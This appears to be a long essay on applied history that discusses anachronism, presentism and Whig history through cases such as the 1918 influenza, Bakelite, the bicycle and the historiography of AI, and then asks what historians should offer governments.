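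Historians can study the past through the present in four ways that matter for applied history, and the 1918 influenza pandemic illustrates all of them. Doctors in 1918 did not know that a virus caused influenza. Many blamed a bacterium and made vaccines against it, and researchers isolated the human virus only in 1933. A historian who studies 1918 because a new flu has appeared is choosing her topic for its present interest. If she writes that a virus killed the soldiers, she is describing the past in present concepts. If she writes that a health officer ignored the virus, she is explaining his actions by knowledge he lacked. If she also condemns the hospitals that turned Black patients away, she may be judging them by values that few of the people running them held.

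Applied history by definition chooses its topics for their present interest. It also has to use present concepts, at least when it compares cases, because an analogy puts two cases under one description and the people in the older case rarely left one that fits both. But it never has to credit those people with knowledge they lacked. Doing so is anachronism, a charge critics have also made against California's report on AI policy, and it leads to bad advice as well as bad history. Doctors in 1918, for example, didn't know that a virus caused influenza. An official who believes they ignored the virus will learn something false about how doctors behave when they don't know what is killing their patients.

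The rule applies to people's choices, not to everything that happened to them. A historian of bubonic plague, to use Armitage's example, has no good reason to do without modern genetics. Moral judgement is also avoidable up to a point. Officials can find out what an old policy did and why people adopted it without applying their own values, but they need those values to decide whether to copy it.

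### Answers to questions nobody had asked

The best-known argument against reading present ideas into the past is Quentin Skinner's *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). Skinner, a historian of political thought at Cambridge, attacked scholars who read the great philosophers for their contributions to supposedly timeless questions. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century opponent of the papacy, who wrote about the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Scholars had argued over whether to credit Marsilius with founding the modern doctrine that a free country must keep these two powers separate.

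Skinner thought it was meaningless to debate whether Marsilius of Padua held the doctrine of the separation of powers. The doctrine grew out of the idea that the fall of the Roman Republic had shown the danger of giving one authority too much power, and nobody suggested that until about two centuries after Marsilius died. Marsilius was following a passage in Aristotle and was not writing about political freedom. Skinner thought that even the scholars who denied him credit for the doctrine missed the point, because they had only looked for it in his book and not found it. To say that an author contributed to a debate is to say what he was trying to do, and nobody can try to contribute to a debate whose terms do not exist yet. It also makes no sense to complain that a thinker failed to reach a doctrine he could not have been looking for, because "failing presupposes trying". By this standard,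 the passage on paper money that Raumer invented for Thucydides was worse than a false quotation, because Thucydides could not have had a view on the subject.

Skinner went further, arguing that philosophy has no perennial problems, "only individual answers to individual questions", and that to demand solutions to our immediate problems from the history of thought is "something like a moral error". He thought we can learn from the past which of our own arrangements are necessary and which are accidents of our circumstances. He was writing about philosophical texts, but a historian who applied his whole argument to wars or epidemics would have little to offer an official beyond that lesson.

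Jeroen Bouterse objects in *Nature and history* (2016), a thesis on how to write the history of science, that Skinner's rule forbids too much. The rule bars any account of what people did that depends on descriptions unavailable to them, which would exclude most sociological and psychological explanations. Under the rule, a historian could not explain a medieval riot by a fall in real wages, since nobody in the crowd had the concept.

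*Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, by the Exeter political philosopher Robert Lamb, criticizes the 2002 version of Skinner's argument that there are no perennial problems. Lamb argues that a problem only has to last a long time to be perennial, just as botanists traditionally call a plant perennial if it grows for at least three years. A philosopher may doubt on general grounds that any question is eternal, but only historical evidence can show whether people kept asking the same question for three centuries. Historians can trace, for instance, who took up the idea of the separation of powers after it was formulated and who disputed it. Skinner conceded in 2002 that Western philosophy contains "long continuities".

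Lamb's reply does not change the verdict on Marsilius, because Marsilius wrote before anyone had formulated the doctrine. But it does allow an applied historian to treat officials of two different periods as facing the same problem, if the records of both periods support this. The debate continues in Adrian Blau's collection *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond* (2026), which argues that many earlier critics caricatured Skinner and ends with Skinner's response.

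### Two presidents and a castle

Lynn Hunt, a historian of the French Revolution, worried less about concepts than about people's sense of superiority over the past. In 2002, as president of the American Historical Association, she wrote a column against interpreting the past in present terms and losing interest in distant periods. The first habit, she argued, encouraged people to feel morally superior to the dead, since the Greeks kept slaves and David Hume was a racist. The second, she warned, could put historians out of business, because sociologists and political scientists could study recent identity politics at least as well.

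Hunt did not think such facts irrelevant, but she objected to the assumption that people who come later see better. Her students at UCLA seize on Hegel's racist remarks about Africa. Then they realise that they are condescending to Hegel on his own principle that truth reveals itself as history advances, and that their successors will be able to do the same to them. In decision-makers, such condescension can also lead to the overconfidence that Stieb feared from the lessons of Iraq.

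Hunt wanted "a fruitful tension" between present concerns and respect for the past, and she accepted that new concerns reveal things historians had overlooked. Armitage complains that her definition of presentism, which amounts to interpreting the past "in presentist terms", is circular, and that a taboo on something so vague discourages good work along with bad. He is right about the definition, but the story about Hegel supports her point without relying on that definition.

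In August 2022 another president of the American Historical Association, James Sweet, took up Hunt's warning and caused a controversy. Sweet, who studies Africa and the African diaspora, pointed out that between 2003 and 2013 the number of new PhDs on topics after 1800 rose by 18 per cent, while the number on earlier topics fell by 4 per cent. He accused the whole discipline of reading the past through "contemporary social justice issues", such as race and gender, and of often ignoring what people valued in their own times. He apologised within two days, especially to Black colleagues, but did not withdraw his complaint about method. According to *Hiding (from the Present) in the Past*, the controversy forced the association to suspend its Twitter account for a time.

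Sweet's best example was Elmina Castle, a former slave-trading depot on the coast of Ghana. He took a tour there that the guide had designed for African Americans, although less than 1 per cent of the Africans who passed through Elmina arrived in North America. Most went to Brazil and the Caribbean. The guide also left out African warfare and African slavery. Sweet also criticised Justice Samuel Alito's use of history in the Supreme Court's recent decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. Alito claimed an "unbroken tradition" of criminal punishment for abortion from the earliest days of the common law until 1973. Sweet replied that Alito had ignored precedents that punished abortion only after "quickening", when the woman first feels the fetus move.

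Priya Satia, a Stanford historian whom the American Historical Association invited to respond to Sweet, pointed out that he had accused his colleagues without citing any of their work. His examples came from a tour guide, judges, a film and The 1619 Project, a series on slavery that a journalist had created for the *New York Times*. Professional historians had filed briefs against the judges' version of history. Satia blamed the decline in the study of earlier periods on cuts to jobs and programmes. She also denied that historians had projected present-day ideas of race onto the past. John Stuart Mill, for example, wrote that different races suited different kinds of government, and Indian rebels in 1857 protested against the everyday humiliations of British racism. She argued that historians who listen only to the powerful will find the past more foreign than it was, because less powerful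 people sometimes held values closer to ours.

Satia's argument about historians is the stronger one, since Sweet gave no evidence against them. Her defence of the visitors to Elmina is less convincing. She asked when popular pilgrimages had ever been about accuracy, and recalled finding meaning at Ellis Island although her parents had landed in Chicago. That may be a fair point about tourists, but a minister who relied on the guide's account would be badly informed about the slave trade. The two historians also agreed on more than the row suggested. Sweet wrote that historical questions often come from present concerns, Satia wrote that historians try to understand the past on its own terms, and neither thought it wrong to choose a topic because it matters now.

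### Governing "technology" before the word

A single modern word can cause the same trouble even without a political quarrel. In *Technology* (2010), Leo Marx, a cultural historian at MIT, traced the word's late acquisition of its present meaning. It entered English in the seventeenth century, meaning a branch of learning, or a treatise, about the mechanic arts. In 1861 the founders of MIT still used it in a limited sense, to mean higher technical education. The Oxford English Dictionary's first example of the word meaning the mechanic arts themselves dates from 1859, but this sense did not catch on in America until around 1900 and became popular only in the 1930s. Before that, people spoke of machinery, inventions, improvements or the useful arts.

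Eric Schatzberg's *Technik Comes to America* (2006) credits the economist Thorstein Veblen with much of the change in the meaning of "technology". Veblen found the concept of *Technik* in German social theory and added its meanings to the English word. Most scholars who borrowed the concept from him missed its subtleties. In the late 1920s, for example, the historian Charles Beard saw technology as a force that determines how society develops, and tied it firmly to progress.

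Leo Marx thinks Americans needed a new word because the old ones no longer fitted. A loom or a steam engine was a single machine, whereas a railway was a large system of machines and people. Ideas about progress had changed too. Franklin and Jefferson valued inventions as a means to a freer and more just society. But when Senator Daniel Webster dedicated a stretch of railway in New Hampshire in 1847, he treated the railway as progress in itself.

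A researcher studying the nineteenth century can gain a good deal from the modern phrase "technology governance". Parliament limited children's hours in textile mills in 1833. Congress passed a law on steamboat boilers in 1838, and in 1844 Parliament made new railway companies run at least one cheap train a day. Historians of child labour, shipping and railways might never compare these laws. By grouping them under one heading, the researcher can ask whether governments acted before or after people got hurt, who carried out the inspections, and whether the owners of the machines helped to write the rules. She can answer these questions without assuming that anyone at the time thought about "technology" in our sense.

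She goes wrong if she treats her heading as a finding and concludes, for example, that governments of the time lacked a coherent technology policy. They lacked one only in the sense that Marsilius lacked a theory of the separation of powers. They could hardly have had a coherent policy for a category they did not use, and saying that they lacked one suggests that they neglected something. An official who reads her study may then take separate rules for separate machines as a sign of failure, when legislators may have sensibly thought that boilers and children's hours had little in common.

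Her choice of meaning also affects what she counts. Schatzberg later distinguished three modern senses of the word: the industrial arts, applied science, and technique. If she means applied science, the electric telegraph qualifies, but much mill machinery may not, because craftsmen developed it by trial and error. If she means technique, even bookkeeping might qualify. Two researchers using different senses could therefore agree about every event but count different laws, and so disagree about how active governments had been.

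Leo Marx worried that people who use the word "technology" start to treat the mechanic arts as a separate thing that changes society almost by itself. A researcher who writes that railway technology outpaced the law leaves out the companies that laid the track, the investors who paid for it and the legislators who granted the charters. This is a serious omission in a study of governance, because these people did much of the governing.

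### Present questions and anachronistic answers

She could try to avoid the problem by using only nineteenth-century words, but she would still choose among them for her own reasons. Armitage argues that historians can't escape the present altogether. He points out that even Leopold von Ranke, the nineteenth-century German historian famous for wanting to show the past as it actually was, asked whether anyone would study history at all "without the impulse of the present". He also cites the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce, who thought all history was contemporary history because practical needs lie behind every historical judgement.

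Present concerns can also produce good history. Oreskes chose to study how the tobacco industry abused science partly because the subject still mattered. Someone who watched the Arab Spring might think of new questions about the French Revolution, though Armitage adds that historians would still look for explanations in the period's own terms. In Bunk's *Beyond the End of History*, Daniel Steinmetz-Jenkins traces the profession's fear of presentism to Cold War universities that were resisting a generation of radical historians. That history may explain why the taboo became so strong, but it doesn't show that the taboo is wrong.

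Armitage takes the defence too far when he says that the past has no existence independent of the present. Historians have only the evidence that survives, which limits what anyone can know about Elmina but does not change where the ships went. If the past depended on the present in that way, it is hard to see how any account of it could be mistaken, or how a historian could correct an official who had it wrong.

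Bouterse's distinction between conceptual and causal anachronism is more useful. Conceptual anachronism means applying a concept to a time when nobody had it, and causal anachronism means claiming that something was the case when it could not have been. Only causal anachronism is always an error, but conceptual anachronism leads to it when the thing described could not have existed without the concept. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whom Bouterse discusses, says that some kinds of thing are more like gloves than like horses. Horses existed before anyone classified them, while nobody makes a glove without some idea of what a glove is. Steamboat boilers were like horses in this respect, since they exploded regardless of what Congress called them. A technology policy is more like a glove, since nobody makes one without some idea of what a technology policy is.

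Whatever a researcher's reasons for asking a question, her answer is anachronistic if it could be true only if people at the time had an idea, knowledge or a choice that they lacked. She can test for this by restating the answer in words those people would have understood and checking it against their records. "Congress passed a law on boilers after explosions had killed passengers" passes this test, but "Congress took a cautious approach to emerging technology" fails unless she can show that its members saw boilers as one case of something larger. She might be able to show this, because the essayist Thomas Carlyle was already calling the period the "Age of Machinery" in 1829.

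An answer can pass this test and still be wrong. Alito's claim about abortion required no idea foreign to the old common law, but if Sweet is right, Alito left out the precedents that didn't suit him. An adviser can do the same while using the language of the period correctly.

Historians also disagree about what people in the past could have thought or done. Andrew Cunningham argued that there were no scientists before the modern period because nobody can do science without knowing it, just as nobody can play a game without knowing it, and natural philosophers believed they were seeking God in nature. Peter Dear replied that natural philosophy was not always about God, and that nineteenth-century science sometimes was. In Bouterse's view, the quarrel depended both on what each of them meant by "science" and on what the natural philosophers had been doing, and accusing anyone of being stuck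 in the present did not help. If a researcher says at the outset what she means by "technology", and what people at the time called the things she is studying, a historian can more easily tell whether they disagree about the word or about the past.

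## What is Whig history, and why do accounts of technology fall into it?

A researcher can use every word in its old sense and still tell a story in which everything seems to lead to the present. The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield called this habit "whig history" and attacked it in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). The Whigs were one of the two main parties in British politics from the late seventeenth century, and their admirers told English history as the growth of liberty and parliamentary government. Butterfield complained that even historians who disliked the reforms of their own day told it this way, and divided people of the past into friends and enemies of progress.

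Butterfield thought whig history began with abridgement, and wrote that all history tends to become more whig "in proportion as it becomes more abridged". Nobody can write down everything that happened in the sixteenth century, so a general historian needs a rule for leaving things out, and the easiest rule is to keep whatever seems to bear on the present. A historian who applies this rule to the Reformation keeps what Martin Luther wrote about freedom and drops most of what his Catholic opponents thought and did. The remaining events form a line from Luther to modern religious liberty, and the historian mistakes it for a line of causes, although it comes from his own choice of what to keep.

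In Butterfield's account, Luther wanted nothing like modern religious liberty. He and his opponents each believed that theirs was the one true religion and that church and society should rest on it alone. Neither side disappeared, so people eventually had to find a way for two religions to exist in one society. Some of our liberty, which both sides would have deplored, came out of that conflict. A historian who leaves out the Catholics, or treats them as an obstacle, therefore loses part of the explanation.

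Butterfield granted that many things would have happened differently if Luther had not defied the pope. The mistake is to count them all as Luther's achievements. Modern America would not exist as it is if Columbus had stayed at home, but it was hardly his work. Butterfield wanted historians to ask how religious liberty arose rather than whom we owe it to.

Butterfield overstated the case when he said that historians can never trace a feature of the modern world to a single cause four centuries earlier. He compared the attempt to working out how much of the price of a suit is due to the spinning jenny, how much to steam power and how much to the weavers. Nobody can divide up the price that way, but a historian can still argue that the suit would have cost more without the machines. Butterfield himself traced religious liberty to the conflict between Protestants and Catholics, which his claim,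 taken strictly, would rule out.

Butterfield had little sympathy for reasoning by analogy. He wrote that a historian's work is to "destroy those very analogies which we imagined to exist". But he also recommended assuming that people in the past were unlike us and then letting any likenesses appear. An applied historian can do this by listing differences before likenesses on Ernest May's sheet of paper.

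### A label with several meanings

"Whig history" became a common insult among historians, who used it as if everyone knew what it meant and nobody would want to write it. The intellectual historian Stefan Collini noted in the London Review of Books that the *Oxford English Dictionary* had no separate entry for "Whig historian" until the 1980s. The examples in that entry mixed histories of English liberty with histories of any kind of progress. Butterfield contributed to the confusion by naming hardly any of the historians he was attacking.

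Butterfield left it unclear whether Whig history is a bias that careful people can avoid or a feature of all large-scale history. A 2012 essay for the American Historical Association argues that the deeper problem is abridgement itself, more than any historian's politics. If that is right, no history short enough for a busy official to read will entirely avoid the problem. Someone writing a briefing can still say what they left out and what rule they used. Butterfield thought assumptions did little harm as long as historians knew they were making them.

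The history of Bakelite, an early synthetic plastic, helps to distinguish Whig history from related habits. According to *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984), many histories of plastics begin with Bakelite's excellent properties and treat its success as a matter of course. But for about ten years after its inventor published the process in 1909, hardly anyone recognised how good it was, and its prospects grew worse during the First World War. In 1918 sellers dumped surplus war stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients, on the market, which made Bakelite cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Otherwise, it might never have become important.

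A historian who studies Bakelite because she worries about plastic waste is presentist only in her choice of topic, which is not a mistake. She would commit survivorship bias, a sampling error, if she tried to work out what makes a material succeed by studying only materials that did. She would show hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, if she blamed manufacturers in 1910 for not foreseeing Bakelite's future. She would be writing Whig history if she arranged events so that Bakelite's merits led straight to the modern plastics industry, and left out the part phenol played.

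These errors often occur together, but correcting one may not correct the others. For example, she could add a hundred failed plastics to her sample and still describe each as a step towards Bakelite or an obstacle to it.

### Who was right?

Historians of science took up the insult most eagerly. In *Whigs and Stories*, the Cambridge historian Nick Jardine found that most other historians kept to the older meaning, in which Whig histories celebrated English liberty, as Macaulay's did. The earliest use he could find among historians of science is from 1961, and by the mid-1970s the word was commonplace. Historians of science were then trying to separate their field from the teaching and promotion of science. They used "Whig" mainly to criticize conceptual anachronism, such as writing about Aristotle's "biology", although Butterfield did not complain about that in his book.

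Jardine thinks this change of meaning reduced a serious problem to quibbles about words. He also argues that a complete ban on knowledge that people in the past lacked would paralyse historians. They could not diagnose an illness from the past, and they could hardly describe a change, because the people at its start did not know where it would lead. The philosopher David Hull had defended presentism on similar grounds in 1979, arguing that historians need present knowledge to reconstruct the past and to explain it to readers. Harrison (1987), in *Whigs, prigs and historians of science*, called the opponents of Whig history priggish.

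The physicist Steven Weinberg went further in The New York Review of Books. He thought the history of science makes no sense unless historians say that Copernicus was right about the solar system and the followers of Ptolemy were wrong. He accepted that nobody can speak of right and wrong in the history of art, fashion or religion, and he left political history open. He wanted to judge ideas and practices, not individuals, and he cared more about methods than about lucky guesses. Democritus said around 400 BC that matter consists of atoms, but he had no observations to support this and no way to test it, so in Weinberg's view he contributed nothing to the methods of science.

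Jardine defends the use of later knowledge, but he agrees with Butterfield that historians should not celebrate the friends of progress or describe the past as bound to lead to the present. Weinberg was therefore only half right to count him among the defenders of Whig history.

Weinberg makes a good case for judging old theories, but judging a theory doesn't explain why people accepted it. One of his own examples shows this. He points out that the simplest versions of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories predict exactly the same apparent motions for the sun, moon and planets, so the truth of Copernicus's theory cannot by itself explain why astronomers came to prefer it.

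His defence covers only part of the history of technology. An engineer who said that a boiler would withstand a certain pressure was right or wrong, whatever people believed at the time. But whether a machine is a success depends on what people want from it, and they may want different things. An institution is even harder to judge, because its founders often disagree about its purpose and their successors may change it. Once a historian has chosen a purpose, such as preventing boiler explosions, she can ask whether a law served it, and later evidence may settle the question. But evidence that a law served one purpose is far from enough to show that the law which survived was the right one.

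### The bicycle without its ending

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker wanted to explain technologies without taking the winner's merits for granted. They cited a count showing that only nine articles in 25 volumes of *Technology and Culture*, a leading journal in the history of technology, were about failed innovations. They argued that historians were using a machine's success as an explanation when the success itself needed explaining. As a remedy, they borrowed the sociology of science's rule of explaining accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way.

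Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. The usual bicycle of the 1870s was the Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, whose rider sat above a very large front wheel. Other designs followed, including the Xtraordinary in 1878, the Facile in 1879 and the Club Safety in 1885, as well as Lawson's Bicyclette. In the conventional story, the first three are amusing aberrations and the Bicyclette is an important step towards the modern bicycle. But manufacturers sold some of the supposed aberrations, while the Bicyclette failed commercially. They write that people in the 1880s saw all these designs as serious rivals.

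Their method begins with a list of the designs that existed at the time, without marking the eventual winner. The researcher then identifies groups whose members saw the machine in the same way. For the Ordinary, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. The researcher then asks what problems each group saw, because nothing counts as a problem unless some group has it. A cautious rider would have worried about falling from the high seat, while a daring one might have enjoyed the risk.

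The last step is to find out how the groups stopped disagreeing, a process sociologists call closure. *The Social Construction*, a set of course notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, uses the air tyre as an example. John Dunlop thought it was the best solution to vibration. Few people liked it at first, since it was ugly and difficult to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not care about vibration. But it also made bicycles faster, which won over important groups of riders. After 1898 people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

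Comfort is a good reason to like the air tyre, and it was what Dunlop had in mind, but it doesn't explain why those riders adopted it. A historian who began with today's bicycle might easily say that it does. An official who relied on that account would wrongly conclude that a new device spreads when it solves the problem its inventor set out to solve.

In the version of the equal treatment rule that Pinch and Bijker took from the sociology of science, researchers look for explanations in society and leave nature out. That seems too strict for bicycles. Speed could help the tyre succeed only if riders cared about it, but the tyre also had to be fast. A researcher can ask the same questions about successful and failed designs without assuming that their performance never mattered.

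A later review, *The Social Construction of Technology*, adds ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations that help explain why some groups have more influence than others. A manufacturer who owned a factory, for example, had more say over which bicycles went on sale than a woman who wanted one she could ride in a skirt. A list of groups can make them all look equally powerful.

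### Technologies in use

Even this story of the bicycle ends around 1898, before most of the world's cycling took place. In *From innovation to use* (1999), the British historian David Edgerton objected that most English-language histories of technology, including recent sociological ones, are histories of innovation. He argued that historians should also study the technologies people used in a given place and period, regardless of when they were invented.

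This changes which machines and people seem important. The historian of science Steven Shapin, in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, summarises Edgerton's view that old and new technologies exist side by side and that the newest are rarely the most significant. A history organised by inventions tends to stop discussing each machine when the next one appears, although people may keep using the old one for decades. It also leaves out most of the world. Edgerton argued in *Creole technologies and global histories* that historians who equate technology with invention can write about little more than a tiny minority of white men.

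Rules have to work for as long as people use a machine, so a researcher who studies only the first law passed after an invention will miss the later inspections, repairs and amendments, which may have done more to protect people. Still, Edgerton's approach requires somebody to decide which uses deserve attention. An official who must decide about a machine that hardly anyone uses yet may also learn more from the early years of older inventions than from the long period when they were in common use.

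### Institutions that lasted

In the history of governance, an institution that still exists is the equivalent of the winning bicycle. Whig historians imagined that generations of Whigs had handed down the British constitution in spite of tyrants and Tories. Butterfield replied that it came from continual clashes between the two parties and consisted of the compromises they had to make, so it is wrong to read it as one side's design.

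An adviser who wants a model for a new institution can make this mistake without any party loyalty. She finds mostly institutions that have survived, reads their founding documents, and concludes that their main features made them last. But some of those features may have been concessions to opponents, and failed institutions may have had the same ones. An institution may also have survived by changing so much that it gave up its original purpose. Someone who proposes an agency for AI on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has to rule out these possibilities before crediting the founders' design for its survival.

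Allison and Ferguson's proposed Council of Historical Advisers raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The survival of its model, the Council of Economic Advisers, shows that presidents can keep a body of academic advisers, but not that they would keep historians. The proposal made to President Carter may be a closer precedent, and anyone who wanted the new council to succeed would need to know why that proposal failed.

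Butterfield's account of the constitution may contain a lesson for people who design institutions. Haughton (2025), in *Dispelling 'das Herbert Butterfieldproblem'*, argues that Butterfield rejected only partisan stories of progress, though most readers have taken his book as an attack on all of them. On this reading, Butterfield believed that progress comes from opponents interacting, and that statesmen should therefore keep them interacting and let neither side crush the other.

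The reading would explain why Butterfield was grateful that the English Puritans were in a minority for so long, since he thought Calvinists had done less for liberty where they were in control. But someone who recommends conflict between parties because it produced a good constitution in Britain is reasoning back from a success, which is the weakness Butterfield found in the Whigs. To support the advice, they would have to look at countries where similar conflicts ended in dictatorship or prolonged civil war.

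### Other beginnings for AI

The history of AI has a conventional story too. It begins with the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, or with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and continues through technical advances to the present. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a special issue of the journal *BJHS Themes*, rejects both beginnings as "origin myths". The contributors instead ask in which histories it makes sense to call so many different systems "AI".

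AI researchers have built quite different kinds of systems. From the 1950s to the 1970s, they wrote programs that treated human reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. From the 1960s to the 1980s, they built expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as "if–then" rules. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of data, now dominates, but it goes back to the 1940s and is older than both. Even so, anyone who starts from today's chatbots can easily tell a story in which machine learning was always going to win and the other approaches were detours or prepared the way for it. Someone writing in the early 1980s could have told the same kind of story ending with expert systems.

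Jonnie Penn, a historian of science who contributed to the issue, is more interested in what symbolic AI and neural networks, the main tool of machine learning today, had in common than in their rivalry. Both camps used mathematical formalisation to claim thinking as a subject for computing. Butterfield similarly described Protestants and Catholics as more like each other than either was like us.

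The issue also covers people who hardly appear in stories about inventors, including those who label data, moderate content or mine the minerals that computers need, and those who paid for the research. Among the funders was the American defence establishment, which often worked through nominally independent bodies such as the RAND Corporation. The contributors place AI in a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s, and they find its history in bureaucracies and factories as well as laboratories. Their cases include the identification of citizens in India and health policy in Argentina.

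This changes where the story of governance starts. If AI began as an idea among scientists at Dartmouth, governments seem to arrive late, to regulate something others made. But governments were involved from early on, as sponsors and customers, if the history of AI includes military funding and official record-keeping. An AI governance researcher then has reason to study defence contracts, labour law and the rules for public databases, even when they don't mention AI.

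The new account also risks becoming Whig history. The introduction traces management, colonialism and control across several centuries and finds that AI repeatedly served to consolidate power. The account no longer has heroes, but it may still treat past events as leading to the present, now as a story of growing domination. Butterfield warned that adding the speech for the prosecution to the speech for the defence does not produce true history.

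The contributors are partly protected against this because they look for accidents and differences instead of a single origin, and their cases range from the Soviet Union to Argentina. But they have not yet shown that sixteenth-century ideas of management help explain machine learning. To show that, they would need evidence of who passed the ideas on and what the engineers did with them, just as a Whig historian would need evidence for each step from Luther to religious liberty.

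## What should historians offer governments?

Finding a gap in someone else's account does not by itself give an official anything to use. Historians disagree about what to offer instead, and some doubt that they should give advice at all. Their proposals range from studies that cover centuries to a post for a historian in the prime minister's office.

### The quarrel over analogies

In 2017, when American broadcasters and newspapers were asking historians to make sense of Donald Trump, Moshik Temkin, who taught history at Harvard's Kennedy School, wrote *Historians Shouldn't Be Pundits* for the *New York Times*. He complained of history in "30-second blasts on cable news", most of it in the form of analogies. He wrote that politicians like analogies because they can pick the ones that serve their agendas.

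Temkin's example was Huey Long, the Depression-era governor of Louisiana, to whom commentators had often compared Trump. Both men ran in the name of the people and attacked the establishment. But Long was self-made, built roads and hospitals, and never engaged in race baiting, so Temkin called the analogy meaningless. To reach that verdict, he had to list the differences as well as the likenesses, as Ernest May recommended. The differences are also useful, because someone who knows that Long built hospitals can ask what a later populist has built. The example is therefore a stronger argument against stopping at likenesses than against making comparisons at all.

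Temkin wanted historians to explain change over time instead. He suggested studying the worship of celebrity, persistent inequality, the damage done by foreign wars and the suppression of votes, according to Past Speaks' *Moshik Temkin's Assertions about the Limits of Analogical-Historical Reasoning* (2017), a blog post that criticised him. Such studies might explain how Trump won, but they would be less useful to an official who has to make a decision within days. Temkin's article also opened by calling Trump a possible danger to the world, which may have put off officials who worked for him.

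Julian Zelizer, a historian at Princeton, replied within hours in The Atlantic, in an exchange with Morton Keller of Brandeis that is partly preserved in Bunk's *Why (Some) Historians Should Be Pundits*. He wrote that most good historians in the media were pointing out that the presidency gives its holders incentives and opportunities to abuse power, not claiming that Trump was Nixon. They explained differences too. Timothy Naftali, for instance, had said on television that Nixon obstructed investigators far more carefully than Trump. Zelizer warned that if historians withdrew, they would leave the whole conversation to people who knew less about the past. Editors were going to publish historical commentary with or without them, and the *Washington Post* launched a section for it the same day, as The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Trump Is the New ________* pointed out.

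This is a good argument against silence, but Temkin had asked historians to say different things. The headline suggested that he wanted silence, but he stressed that he hadn't written it, according to Crikey, an Australian news site. By 2020 the two men's views were closer. In *How to Interpret Historical Analogies*, a guide for the magazine Psyche, Temkin discussed a congresswoman who had called American immigration detention centres concentration camps. He thought the analogy was flawed but said it captured something essential. He now objected mainly to people who use analogies as a substitute for historical analysis, or who believe that history repeats itself.

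Philip Zelikow, a historian who has served in several American administrations, gave a more practical version of Temkin's advice at the Hoover Institution meeting in 2026. He distinguished direct history, the history of the case at hand, from indirect history, the history of other cases that might resemble it. Direct history, he said, is usually more useful. At the time, the American and Mexican governments were pursuing the leaders of drug cartels. Hardly anyone discussing the policy seemed to remember that Mexico had tried this "kingpin" strategy under President Felipe Calderón between 2006 and 2012. Zelikow judged that it had been ineffective and even counterproductive.

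An official who learns about Calderón still has to reason from an old case to a new one, but the country, the border and many of the institutions are the same, so fewer differences can make the inference wrong. However, there is no direct history to draw on when a problem is new, which is when people most want an analogy.

### The long view

Jo Guldi, a historian of Britain, and David Armitage, who later wrote the defence of presentism, thought that historians had lost influence with governments by studying periods that were too short. In *The History Manifesto* (2014), they urged their colleagues to use large digital collections to write histories covering centuries, and to apply them to problems such as climate change, inequality and global governance. A slogan on the cover recommended planning for the next five hundred years rather than the next five.

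To support their diagnosis, they wrote that many if not most professional historians had retreated to studying periods of five to fifty years between 1975 and 2005. They relied on the historian Benjamin Schmidt's data on American doctoral dissertations, and said that the average period covered had fallen from about 75 years in 1900 to about 30 in 1975.

Deborah Cohen and Peter Mandler attacked these figures in *On The History Manifesto* (2015), an exchange in the *American Historical Review*. In the book's own chart, the average for 1900 was almost exactly 50 years, and by 1975 the figure had been rising for more than a decade. Cohen and Mandler then looked at nearly 1,100 research monographs that the journal had reviewed in eight sample years between 1926 and 2006. The monographs' median time span more than doubled between 1966 and 1986, when on Guldi and Armitage's account it should have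 been shrinking.

Armitage and Guldi replied with a much larger dataset, the date ranges in the titles of about 68,000 American dissertations. The median range reached 80 years in the 1920s, fell to about 30 in the 1960s, rose to about 60 by the late 1990s and passed 80 again only in the last few years. They wrote that the remaining question was when the long view had started to come back.

The new figures support their argument less than they suggested. The figures show a fall and a recovery, which weakens Cohen and Mandler's claim that there was little long-range work to retreat from. But the fall came before 1970, and the generation that the book blamed was studying longer periods, not shorter ones. Titles are also a crude measure. The journal's introduction to the exchange pointed out that the most famous work of long-term history, Fernand Braudel's book on the Mediterranean in the age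 of Philip II, would count as covering 71 years if judged by its title.

It matters more to a government whether long histories are more useful than short ones. Cohen and Mandler complained that the book gave no recent example of a link between the length of time a study covers and its importance for policy. Their counterexample was a 2002 report by a group of historians on the conduct of Dutch troops during the Srebrenica massacre, which lasted a few days in 1995. The Dutch government fell after the report was published. Armitage and Guldi pointed to New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown and where long histories have led to major changes.

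Both examples fit Cohen and Mandler's view that the question should decide the period. A historian may have to go back to the 1840s to find out who took a piece of land and by what right, but the tribunal's methods would have been little use for establishing what some soldiers did in one week of July. Inequality, one of the manifesto's own subjects, has grown in the West mostly over the past few decades, so it calls for short studies as well as long ones. Guldi and Armitage accept that the two kinds of study should be used together, which is sensible but makes their manifesto milder.

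In their reply, Armitage and Guldi also cited figures that Justin Wolfers had published in the *New York Times* on how often the newspaper mentioned different professions. It mentioned historians more often than economists until the mid-1960s, and less often after that. The book dates historians' retreat from the 1970s, so the retreat is hard to blame for a change that began earlier. Armitage and Guldi granted that the figures probably reflect the success of economists more than any failure by historians.

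### A habit of mind

Francis Gavin, who directs the Kissinger Center at Johns Hopkins University, would rather give officials a way of thinking than a body of findings. He calls it "historical sensibility", a temperament that is comfortable with uncertainty and alert to context. *The Lost Art Of Thinking Historically*, an essay adapted from his book *Thinking Historically* (2025), introduces the idea with the story of a man who held up an open umbrella in sunshine as President Kennedy's car passed him in Dallas, seconds before the shooting. Conspiracy theorists took the umbrella for a signal or a disguised gun. In 1978 a warehouse worker named Louie Steven Witt told a congressional committee that he had only been heckling. He had meant the umbrella as a Munich analogy, which nobody had understood. It stood for Neville Chamberlain, who appeased Hitler while Kennedy's father was ambassador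 in London. Someone with historical sensibility could have accepted not knowing what the umbrella meant until Witt testified.

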